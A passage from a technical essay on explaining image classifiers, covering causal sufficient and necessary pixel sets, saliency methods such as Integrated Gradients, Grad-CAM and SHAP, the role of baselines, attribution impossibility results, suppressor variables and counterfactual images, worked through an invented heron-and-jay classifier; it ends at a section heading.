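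A heron in a marsh is a harder case because the image contains both the marsh and the long neck. Masking either one leaves the other, so m stays at 3. If we judged each cue by whether the label would change without it, we would conclude that neither mattered. Halpern's necessity condition avoids this result because it requires only that a fact be *part* of a cause. Removing both cues is the smallest change that produces "jay", so each is part of a cause. Each is also sufficient alone, so the label has two explanations, the marsh and the neck.

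*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) sets out a measure called responsibility, which can be used to grade the two explanations if they seem too generous. A fact's responsibility is 1/(1 + n), where n is the smallest number of other facts that must also change before it makes a difference. The marsh has a responsibility of 1 for the jay, because nothing else has to change. For the heron in the marsh, the neck would have to be removed first, so the marsh has a responsibility of 1/2.

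Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a photograph of a cat. They consider three explanations perfectly acceptable: the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Mothilal and colleagues had earlier adapted the definition to require that an explanation contain a whole cause in every situation, so only the three groups combined would qualify. Chockler and Halpern object with the example of an election in which three people may vote and one vote is enough to win. If all three vote for the candidate, any one of the votes explains the victory.

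I think this is right about what counts as an explanation, but a user who learns only that the neck was sufficient for "heron" could easily assume that the classifier ignores marshes. Anyone checking for shortcuts needs the other explanations too.

In practice, few facts guarantee a label in every situation. Chockler and Halpern therefore attach probabilities to the situations and grade a partial explanation by its goodness, a pair of numbers (α, β). The number β is a lower bound on the probability that setting the pixels to the values in the explanation produces the label. The number α is a lower bound on the probability that the necessity condition holds, among situations that have both the facts and the label.

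Suppose K consists of the four pictures in the first section's table, all equally likely. The marsh explains "heron" with goodness (1, 1). The blue plumage has an α of 0, because altering it never helps to change a label. Its β is 0.75, because all four birds are blue and three of them are labelled "heron", so β alone would make the plumage look like a fairly good reason.

### Explaining an absence

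Some labels depend on what is missing from a picture. Chockler and Halpern discuss a classifier that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour". One can explain "tumour" by pointing to the tumour. For "no tumour", the definition requires pixels whose values make that label very likely, and at least some of those values would have to be different for the label to be "tumour".

Less than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so nearly every scan from the general population is labelled "no tumour", whatever the value of any particular pixel. If a pixel in a healthy scan would look different with a tumour at that spot, its α and β could both be quite high, but nobody would accept that one pixel as the reason for ruling out a tumour.

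Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but change the situations it is applied to. They take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and they require α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely sites, much as a radiologist points to the most suspicious regions and says why they are harmless. Medical knowledge can shorten the explanation. If tumours have a known minimum size, a net of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that would rule out a tumour. Chockler and Halpern say that existing tools could not produce such explanations because they start by ranking pixels by importance. A tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no pixel ranks above another.

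The invented classifier outputs "jay" whenever it finds neither a wetland nor a long neck, so the label works like "no tumour". For the jay in the wood, the full explanation is "no wetland and no long neck", with goodness (1, 1) over the same four pictures. "No wetland" alone has goodness (1, 0.5), since removing the wetland from all four would give "jay" for only two of them. The blue plumage counts slightly against "jay" in this classifier, though a birdwatcher might mention it as a reason for the label.

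### Definitions from logic and from inside the network

Researchers who explain classifiers with formal logic use a stricter definition. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves that this is equivalent to a causal explanation for which K contains every possible input. The marsh meets even this definition, because four of the eight possible combinations of W, L and B include a wetland, and the classifier labels all four "heron".

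The guarantee is much harder to achieve for a real photograph. It must hold whatever values the other pixels take, including values that depict a large jay, so the set of pixels that guarantees "heron" would probably have to be large. The algorithms are also practical only for restricted kinds of model, such as monotonic ones. In the masking setting, a classifier is monotonic if revealing more of a picture never removes a label that a smaller part was enough to produce. The heron-and-jay classifier is monotonic with respect to "heron", because adding a cue never lowers m.

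Image networks are not monotonic, as an example from Kelly and Chockler shows. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of the photograph's pixels was enough to reproduce that label. When they added a few more of its pixels (the paper gives the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another), the label changed to "eft", a young newt. So pixels that are enough to produce a label when everything else is masked may not produce it when other parts of the picture are restored.

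*Explaining Image Classifiers* and the logical definitions relate inputs to outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define explanation for researchers who study a network's internals. Such an explanation must be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace the causes step by step from input to output, and be falsifiable. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match.

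Someone might explain the invented classifier as computing W + L - W × L when it actually computes max(W, L). Both expressions equal 1 if either cue is present and 0 otherwise, so they agree on every picture, however it is masked. The explanation would be behaviourally faithful, but it describes a multiplication that the classifier never performs.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress. The owner of the marsh jay's photograph needs to know that the marsh determined the label, and an input-output explanation is enough for that. An engineer who wants to remove the shortcut without damaging the response to long necks needs to know where and how the network combines the two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also focus mainly on how a network behaves over a range of inputs, so their definition is less suited to explaining one label.

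### Computing the sets

A person can check every subset of three cues by hand, but a 224-by-224-pixel image has 2^50,176 subsets of pixels. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) proved in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that deciding whether a given set of pixels is exactly a sufficient set is co-NP-complete, and Kelly and Chockler prove the same for necessary sets. Roughly, this means that a wrong candidate has a short disproof, such as a smaller part of it that also yields the label, but no known method can confirm a correct candidate without an exponential amount of checking in the worst case.

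Non-monotonic behaviour is part of the difficulty. If a classifier is monotonic, one can confirm that a set of pixels is minimal by removing each pixel in turn and checking that the label is lost each time. This test isn't enough for a network like the one that changed its label from ladybug to newt, because removing one pixel might lose the label and removing twenty might restore it. Testing single pixels therefore doesn't show what happens when larger groups are removed.

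Practical tools therefore settle for approximate answers. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, ranked pixels by how often the label survived when random parts of the picture were hidden, and then revealed pixels in that order until the label returned. ReX, the tool that Kelly and Chockler extend, keeps the second step and improves the ranking. Chockler and colleagues describe how it works:

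1. ReX cuts the picture at random into four rectangles and runs the network on every combination of them, with the rest masked.
2. It gives each rectangle a share of responsibility. A rectangle that yields the label alone gets 1, and two rectangles that yield it only together get 1/2 each.
3. It cuts the successful rectangles into four again and repeats the test, usually until a piece has fewer than 10 pixels.
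4. It starts again from new random cuts, 20 times by default, and averages the results into a ranking of all the pixels.
5. It begins with a fully masked picture and restores pixels in order of rank until the network outputs the original label. The restored pixels are the sufficient set.

The number of times ReX runs the network grows only linearly with the number of pixels. Kelly and Chockler change the last step so that ReX masks pixels in the original picture as it restores them to the blank one. ReX stops when the network gives the label to the restored pixels but not to what remains of the original. The resulting set of pixels, which Kelly and Chockler call a complete explanation, is both sufficient and necessary. On ResNet-50, computing all the sets took about 6 seconds per image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses both the sufficient and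 the complete sets from ReX on medical images.

The procedure is greedy and never removes a pixel once it has restored it, so the explanation can include pixels it does not need. If the ranking for the marsh jay put the plumage first, ReX would restore the plumage, get "jay", restore the marsh, get "heron", and return both cues. Sun and colleagues expected such redundancy to be small and noted that people tend to prefer explanations with a little redundancy. In this case, though, the explanation would suggest that the plumage was a reason for the label "heron", when it played no part in it.

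The complete sets also show how the network classifies the rest of the picture. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "colobus", a kind of monkey. When the complete set, mostly around the muzzle, was masked, it output "guenon", another monkey. For the ladybug, the remainder became "leaf beetle". With a thousand possible labels, a necessary set explains why the network output "colobus" rather than anything else, but the user can't choose which label replaces it. Someone who wants to know why a network output "heron" rather than "jay" has to look for a change that produces "jay" specifically. For the invented classifier, the two questions are the same because there are only two labels.

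### Label and confidence need different parts of the picture

Sufficient sets are often small. Kelly and Chockler found that they averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image, across three networks and three collections of photographs. But they counted a set as sufficient whenever it reproduced the label, even at a much lower confidence. ReX needed about 53% of the image on average to reproduce both the label and the original confidence.

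A sufficient set of pixels can differ greatly from a complete one. ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. The sufficient set was very small, and the network labelled it "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest of a thousand probabilities. The complete set raised the confidence to 0.757, higher than for the whole photograph, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to 0.60, ReX had to add pixels until it had restored 82% of the image. Oddly, the network also labelled those added pixels "washbasin" on their own.

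The picture of the jay beside the marsh has the same structure on a smaller scale. The classifier labels the marsh alone "heron" with confidence 0.88, and labels the picture "jay" when the marsh is removed, so the marsh explains the label. Adding the plumage doesn't change the label but raises the confidence to 0.95, whereas the extra pixels in the washbasin picture lowered it.

Kelly and Chockler let the user set a number δ, and the pixels chosen as an explanation must yield the label with at least δ times the original confidence. For the marsh jay, a δ of 0.9 requires a confidence of 0.86, and the marsh alone is enough. A δ of 1 requires the full 0.95, so the explanation must include the plumage. A report that omits a sufficient set's confidence leaves out something important, because a set that scores 0.04 only weakly supports an explanation of a label given at 0.60.

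The sets also depend heavily on the network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 networks on the same photographs and found that the average set covered between 5% and 25% of the image, depending on the network. Sets from the best network of each design overlapped little, with averages from 0.14 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. A sufficient set therefore describes only one network's response to a picture, and another network that gives the same label may need quite different pixels.

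Kelly and colleagues also found that the sets for wrong labels were larger, by about 2.6 percentage points of the image, and they suggest using size as an extra check on a label. The difference looks too small to show whether a single label is wrong, since Chockler and colleagues measured an average size of 3.3% on ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The location of the set can be more informative. The best networks all labelled one grey fox "hyena", and none of their sets included the tail, whose black stripe and tip would have helped a person recognise the fox.

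Finding several sufficient sets for one picture can expose a bad reason that a single set would miss. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) looked for sets that did not overlap. With ResNet-50, 3,590 of 3,923 ImageNet photographs had at least two such sets, and 1,871 still did when each set also had to keep 90% of the original confidence. In one photograph labelled "tennis racket", two of the sets included part of the racket and gave confidences of about 0.23. A third contained only part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25. A tool that stopped after one of the racket sets would have missed the shorts, and the network would have seemed to rely on the racket. The same problem would arise with the heron in the marsh if the tool reported only its neck.

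### Choosing what to put under the mask

All these results depend on the baseline, the values that replace the masked pixels. ReX uses 0 by default and applies it after the usual preprocessing, so the masked area is not necessarily black. Almost every masked picture is unlike anything in the training data, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. A network has a small sufficient set only if it still gives the original label to a nearly blank picture, so the size of the set partly measures how the network responds to blank areas. A small set therefore does not show that the network used only 4% of the original photograph.

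*Back to the Baseline* (2025) points out that black or grey patches used to mask part of an image look empty to people but carry information for a network, depending on its training. Filling the masked area realistically can also mislead. In the paper's example, a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the background is masked and a program fills it with a realistic reconstruction, the snow returns, so the network may still give the same label and the user may wrongly conclude that the background did not matter.

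The same could happen with the jay beside the marsh. If the network detects water in a flat blue-grey mask, or if a program fills the masked area with more marsh, W stays at 1 and every masked version gets the label "heron". The search would then return an empty set, because the fully masked picture already has the label to be explained.

Masking with 0 also produces an empty set for the jay in the wood, because a picture with no cues has m = -4 and is already labelled "jay", so nothing needs restoring. Kelly and Chockler allow the user to mask with another photograph instead. If the heron in the marsh supplies the masked values, the jay in the wood keeps its label only when the absence of wetland and the absence of the neck are both restored. The logical definition gives the same explanation. The baseline works like a foil, because the explanation shows why a picture is labelled differently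 from the baseline, whether that is a blank picture or a photograph of a heron.

Masking also assumes that pixels do not affect one another. Chockler and Halpern suspect that pixels may be causally connected, and leave this to future work. Chockler and colleagues reply that covering one part of a photograph leaves every other pixel unchanged. That is true of a stored image file but not of the scene itself, where draining the marsh would also remove the jay's reflection and change the light on its feathers.

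## Locating the evidence with a saliency map

A sufficient set only separates the pixels that are enough for a label from the rest. A saliency map scores every pixel or region for its importance to the classifier's output and shows the scores as colours over the picture. With a map of the jay beside the marsh, a user can see at a glance whether the high scores lie on the bird or on the water. It is harder to tell what the scores mean, because the common methods calculate quite different quantities.

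### Methods that use gradients

The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given picture x₀ a linear function approximates its logit S:

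S(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

The map shows the largest absolute value of w across the colour channels at each pixel. A single backward pass through the network computes all the values.

A bright pixel is therefore one where a small change would affect the logit a lot, whether or not the pixel contains any evidence for the label. Suppose the cues of the heron-and-jay classifier could take any value between 0 and 1. For the marsh jay, the gradient of m would be 6 for the wetland, 0 for the neck and 1 for the plumage, which looks right. But for the jay in the wood, the gradient for the wetland would also be 6, although that picture has no wetland.

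The gradient can also miss evidence that decided the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet without x the output would be 0 instead of 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by comparing the picture x with a baseline x', usually a black image:

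score of pixel i = (x_i - x'_i) × ∫ ∂F(x' + α(x - x'))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In effect, the software fades the picture in from black, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

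A bright pixel in this map is assigned a large share of the difference between F(x) and F(x'). The scores add up to that difference, a property called completeness. In practice the software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the total and add steps if it doesn't match the difference. They applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries.

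Integrated Gradients also depends on how the network responds to half-faded pictures, which nobody would need it to classify. When a heron in a marsh fades in, W and L rise together, so max(W, L) is tied all the way and the scores depend on how the software breaks ties. If it always picks W, the wetland gets 6 and the neck gets 0. A classifier that computed W + L - W × L instead of max(W, L) would give the same output for every real combination of cues, but the wetland and the neck would each get 3.

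Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of feature maps. Each feature map A_k is a grid of numbers showing where in the picture one filter responded. The calculation has two steps:

weight of map k = average of ∂S/∂A_k over all cells of the grid

score of a cell = max(0, sum over k of weight k × A_k at that cell)

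An invented network has two feature maps on a 2-by-2 grid. One map responds to reeds, with a value of 2 in both lower cells, and has a weight of 1.5 for "heron". The other responds to a jay's barred wing, with a value of 3 at the top right and 1 at the bottom right, and has a weight of -1 for "heron". The weighted sums are 0 and -3 in the upper row and 3 and 2 in the lower row. Grad-CAM changes the -3 to 0, so the user sees colour on the reeds but none at the top right, where the response to the wing is strongest.

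A bright area marks where features that favour the label responded strongly. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other labels, and they found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. But this step leaves out the barred wing, which would help someone who asks why the output was "heron" rather than "jay". The grid is also coarse. In the VGG network it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering about 16 by 16 pixels.

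### Methods that hide parts of the picture

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion, which needs no gradients. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. A region's score is the output for the whole picture minus the output with that region covered, so a region is bright if covering only that region lowers the output. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the label to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the car, but the label was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the label depended on it.

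Shapley scores come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier methods together under this idea and named the result SHAP. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the group S are present, and let d be the number of features. Then

score of feature j = sum over all groups S without j of [|S|! (d - |S| - 1)! / d!] × [v(S and j) - v(S)]

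The formula describes a procedure that starts from a fully masked picture, restores the features one at a time, and records how much the output changes when feature j returns. The result is the average of that change over every possible order of restoring the features.

Three cues can be restored in six orders. For the marsh jay, restoring the wetland raises m by 6 in every order and restoring the plumage raises it by 1. The neck was never there, so it adds nothing. The scores for wetland, neck and plumage are therefore 6, 0 and 1, which add up to 7, the rise in m from -4 to 3. For the heron in a marsh, the wetland is restored before the neck in three of the orders and adds 6 each time. In the other three, the neck has already been restored and the wetland adds nothing, so the wetland's average is 3. The neck also averages 3.

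| Picture | Method | W | L | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay beside a marsh | Shapley | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Jay beside a marsh | Occlusion, one cue at a time | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Heron in a marsh | Shapley | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Heron in a marsh | Occlusion, one cue at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the heron, an occlusion map would colour only the plumage, the one cue that can't change the label. Only covering the marsh and the neck together would change it. The occlusion and Shapley scores are both correct. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one cue while keeping the others, whereas Shapley scores divide up the whole rise from the masked picture.

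Shapley scores and Integrated Gradients can disagree too, even with the same baseline. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is 0 for both, and the input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. As the input fades in, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. With Shapley scores, the first feature restored changes nothing and the second adds 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/2. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

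Rankings are also fragile when features are nearly tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that when two correlated features mattered equally, their order in a Shapley ranking flipped about half the time. Marshes and herons' necks are correlated in the training pictures, so if they mattered equally, the choice of the marsh as the "top" reason for the heron's label would be almost random.

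The table below compares what the methods require and where each is most useful.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for one picture | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Network weights | One forward and one backward pass | To see which tiny changes would affect the output most |
| Integrated Gradients | Network weights | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | When a sensible baseline exists and the scores should add up |
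| Grad-CAM | Weights and a convolutional layer | One forward and a partial backward pass | For a quick look at whether the object or the background mattered |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per position of the square | To learn what happens when one region disappears |
| Shapley | Outputs only | 2^d runs for d regions, or a sample of them | When a few named regions may overlap in what they contribute |

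Exact Shapley scores for single pixels are infeasible to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels, which can be added back in 10,000! different orders. Software therefore groups pixels into regions and samples the combinations. For the marsh jay, it is reasonable to run Grad-CAM first, because it takes little compute, and then cover whatever it highlights to see whether the label changes.

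### The baseline behind the scores

Every additive method compares the input with some reference, whether or not the user notices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual references as zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training set, and a blurred copy of the picture. They argue that a map means something only relative to such choices, and that researchers should publish the choices with the map. They cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

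Shapley scores for the invented classifier show how much such scores depend on the baseline. In each row, "restoring" a cue means switching it from its baseline value to its value in the picture.

| Picture | Baseline | W | L | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay beside a marsh | No cues | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Jay beside a marsh | Jay in a wood | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Jay beside a marsh | Heron on dry sand | 3 | -3 | 0 | 0 |
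| Jay beside a marsh | Heron in a marsh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jay in a wood | No cues | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jay in a wood | Heron in a marsh | -3 | -3 | 0 | -6 |

Comparing the marsh jay with the jay in the wood explains most clearly why it came out as "heron", since the marsh is the only difference between them. A comparison with the heron on dry sand shows that the marsh makes up for the missing heron's neck. A comparison with the heron in a marsh gives only scores of zero, because the output is the same for both images and there is no difference to divide up.

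As with sufficient sets, the saliency map for the jay in the wood shows the missing wetland and neck as reasons only if the baseline contains them. In real photographs, two birds rarely sit in the same place, so swapping pixels between photographs mixes two scenes.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and whose score for the label is near zero. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" was zero. A map made with that picture as the baseline would include traces of the alteration.

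Some versions of SHAP fill in missing features with what usually accompanies the visible ones, instead of using a fixed baseline. This conditional approach avoids unrealistic pictures, but it can give credit to a cue that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier uses m = -4 + 6W + B, with no term for the neck, and half its training pictures are herons in marshes and half are jays in woods. All the birds are blue. The average m is 0. Given only a long neck, the expected m is 3, because every long neck in training came with a marsh. For a heron in a marsh, the neck and the wetland then get 1.5 each. This split is wrong as an account of what the classifier relied on, so masking is the better choice for that purpose, even though its pictures look odd.

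### The impossibility theorem

A region can have a high score even when changing it would not change the output, though users often assume otherwise. For the heron in a marsh, the marsh scores 3, but removing it has no effect on the output. A second classifier, with m = -4 + 3W + 3L + B, has the same Shapley scores of 3, 3 and 1 for this heron, but removing the marsh lowers its m to 0 and its confidence to 0.5. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which of the two classifiers produced them.

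Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers every method that satisfies two axioms:

- Completeness. The scores add up to the output for the picture minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

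Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include models that behave in any way the user might want to test within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this last condition.

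The proof uses a construction that works even with one pixel. Suppose the pixel's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. In model A, the output equals the pixel's value. In model B, the output rises to 2 when the pixel is at 0.5, then falls to 1 when the pixel reaches 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 overall, so by completeness the pixel's score must be 1 in both models. Yet brightening the pixel a little would raise model A's output and lower model B's. Linearity extends the argument to pictures with many pixels, because the other pixels can contribute nothing in models built this way.

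Suppose a user must decide from the scores whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the output. Let p be the chance of a correct answer when the output rises, and q the chance when it falls, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p + q cannot exceed 1, which a coin toss already achieves with p = q = 0.5.

This is a worst-case result over a rich class of models, so the scores may still be informative for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived cases. In a family of simple curves, ax^n - x with a random a, the sign of the score differed from that of the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them image collections. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on almost every test. On images,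 the plain gradient and the other local methods they tried were also close to guessing.

The image tests were severe, though. They used single pixels, ten per picture, and changes of up to a tenth of the pixel's range. One pixel rarely matters much in a photograph, so failing this test is only weak evidence that a map can't pick out a whole marsh.

The most direct replies to the theorem point to cases it doesn't cover. Most methods recover a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Another reply is that a complete score is meant to divide up the difference from a baseline, which it may do perfectly well even if it is useless for predicting the effect of an edit. This fits Sarpong and Commey's view that scores hold only relative to their assumptions. However, they inaccurately describe the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small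 set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do meet both axioms, and the theorem instead limits what a user can infer from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to state the question precisely and then run the model on many changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a pixel. Then n random trials within a distance δ will detect a change larger than ε with a probability of at least

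1 - (1 - 2ε/(Lδ))^n

and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance for one pixel. The number grows exponentially, and for ten pixels, such as a small watermark, it is roughly 20,000. A user with a definite suspicion can do much better. To find out whether the label "heron" depends on the marsh, it is enough to cover the marsh and run the classifier once.

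### Suppressor variables

A map can also highlight something that has no connection with the right label. A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself, but helps the classifier to cancel noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a calculation with two features:

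x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here z is the signal, 1 for one class and -1 for the other, and η is noise. A classifier that computes x₁ - x₂ recovers z exactly, so it is always right.

For example, let x₁ be the bird's brightness, which depends on the species and the light, and let x₂ be the sky's brightness, which depends only on the light. Herons have z = 1 and jays have z = -1. A heron in dull light (η = 0) and a jay in bright light (η = 2) both have x₁ = 1, so the bird's brightness doesn't distinguish them. Subtracting the sky's brightness gives 1 for the heron and -1 for the jay.

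With zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores for a linear classifier both equal each feature's weight times its value. For the jay in bright light, the bird gets 1 and the sky gets -2. A saliency map would therefore make the sky look like strong evidence for "jay" and the jay itself like evidence for "heron", even though bright skies are no more common over jays than over herons.

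In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) list many popular methods that behave this way, including the plain gradient, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They suggest that the lighting, the weather or an object in front of the subject could act as a suppressor in photographs. They argue that a highlighted feature should at least be statistically associated with the right label, because people who use maps to check models or discover causes assume that it is. They trace the failure to the habit of designing algorithms without ever defining the problem they should solve.

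The classifier does use the sky. Setting the sky's brightness to 0 in the file changes the output from -1 to 1 and the label from "jay" to "heron", so a faithful explanation of this label has to include the sky. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes features that influence a model from features that are statistically related to the label, and the sky belongs only to the first group. A reader would be wrong to conclude that the classifier treats bright skies as a sign of jays.

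Haufe and colleagues even doubt that such a model "uses" the feature, since its output does not depend on the noise. They have a point about the scene, because brighter sunshine would raise x₁ and x₂ together and leave the output at -1. Editing the sky alone changes the label because it breaks a connection that holds in every real photograph.

Colour on the background of a saliency map does not prove that the classifier used a shortcut. Covering the region does not prove it either, because the label can change whether or not the region is a shortcut. The user has to look at the training pictures. Marshes appeared with herons there, so the marsh is a shortcut, but the sky was not associated with either bird. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. In their example, the normal level of a physiological marker of a disease differs between men and women, though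 the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts this difference, and a doctor who sees sex highlighted might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk.

Some methods, such as Pattern, do give the suppressor a score of zero. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, this covariance is 0 for the sky and, if the two species are equally common, 1 for the bird. Pattern needs data as well as a model, and it describes the model's behaviour over many pictures rather than one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) pursues the same goal for non-linear models.

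### Which question a map answers

The foil matters for maps as much as for explanations in words. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort maps by whether they compare the label with an alternative and by how broad the category is. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" are separate questions. Most software produces maps only for the first and simplest.

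Suppose the snout in a photograph adds 5 to the logit for "husky" and 5 to the logit for "shih-tzu", while the pale eyes add 2 to "husky" and nothing to "shih-tzu". A saliency map for "husky" highlights the snout most. A map for the difference between the two logits gives the snout 0 and the eyes 2. Both maps are correct, but only the second helps a user who wants to know why the dog was not classified as a shih-tzu.

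Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to such questions and tested them by masking the brightest parts of each map. For questions about two similar labels, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 22.6, SHAP 15.9 and Integrated Gradients 13.5. The order was the same for the other three types of question. The researchers attribute Integrated Gradients' low scores to its scattered maps. The test probably favours maps with compact bright areas, since masking scattered pixels often has little effect on a network's output. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how well the methods find regions than to how good they are in general.

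Even with the right question and a good baseline, a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM easily located a cat in their example, but that the heat map left unclear why the network had called it a "tiger cat" rather than some other cat. Combining the map with a finer gradient method brought out the stripes, ears and eyes, but a person still had to recognise these features and guess which ones mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise say their scores leave out the interactions between features and the logic the network applies to them.

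In a real photograph of the marsh jay, a map might highlight the whole lower half. The map would look much the same whether the network had responded to the reeds, the colour of the water, the bird's reflection or the flat line of the far bank.

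## Finding what would have changed the label with counterfactual images

Someone could test whether the reeds led to "heron" by removing only the reeds from the photograph. If the classifier then outputs "jay", the label depended on the reeds, and the edited photograph is a counterfactual image, which is a version of the original changed as little as possible to get a different label.

### The search as an optimisation problem

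Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. To find one, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for the input x' with the lowest value of

λ (f(x') - y')² + d(x, x')

Here f(x') is the network's output, y' is the output the user wants, and d measures the distance between x' and the original input x. The program increases λ until f(x') is close enough to y'.

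For the jay beside the marsh, let f be the probability of "heron", let y' be 0, and let d be the number of altered cues. Once λ passes 1.1, removing the marsh has a lower total than leaving the picture alone. Removing it lowers the probability of "heron" from 0.95 to 0.05 and changes the label to "jay". If λ rose above about 520, the program would also remove the blue plumage, because that lowers the probability to 0.02. The search therefore has to stop once the label changes, or it will alter cues that did not decide the label.

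| Picture | Change | m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay beside a marsh | Remove the marsh | -3 | jay, 0.95 |
| Jay beside a marsh | Remove the blue plumage | 2 | heron, 0.88 |
| Heron on dry sand | Remove the long neck | -3 | jay, 0.95 |
| Heron in a marsh | Remove the marsh or the neck | 3 | heron, 0.95 |
| Heron in a marsh | Remove both | -3 | jay, 0.95 |

The marsh jay and the sand heron had identical reports but have different counterfactuals. Changing the label of the heron in a marsh requires removing both cues.

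The smallest change that alters a prediction depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades. For a student with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39, it predicted slightly better than average results. They looked for the smallest change that would make the prediction exactly average. Using squared distance, they got a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. They then added up the absolute changes, each divided by the variable's typical spread, which favours changing few variables. This left the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34.

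### Why changing pixels freely explains nothing

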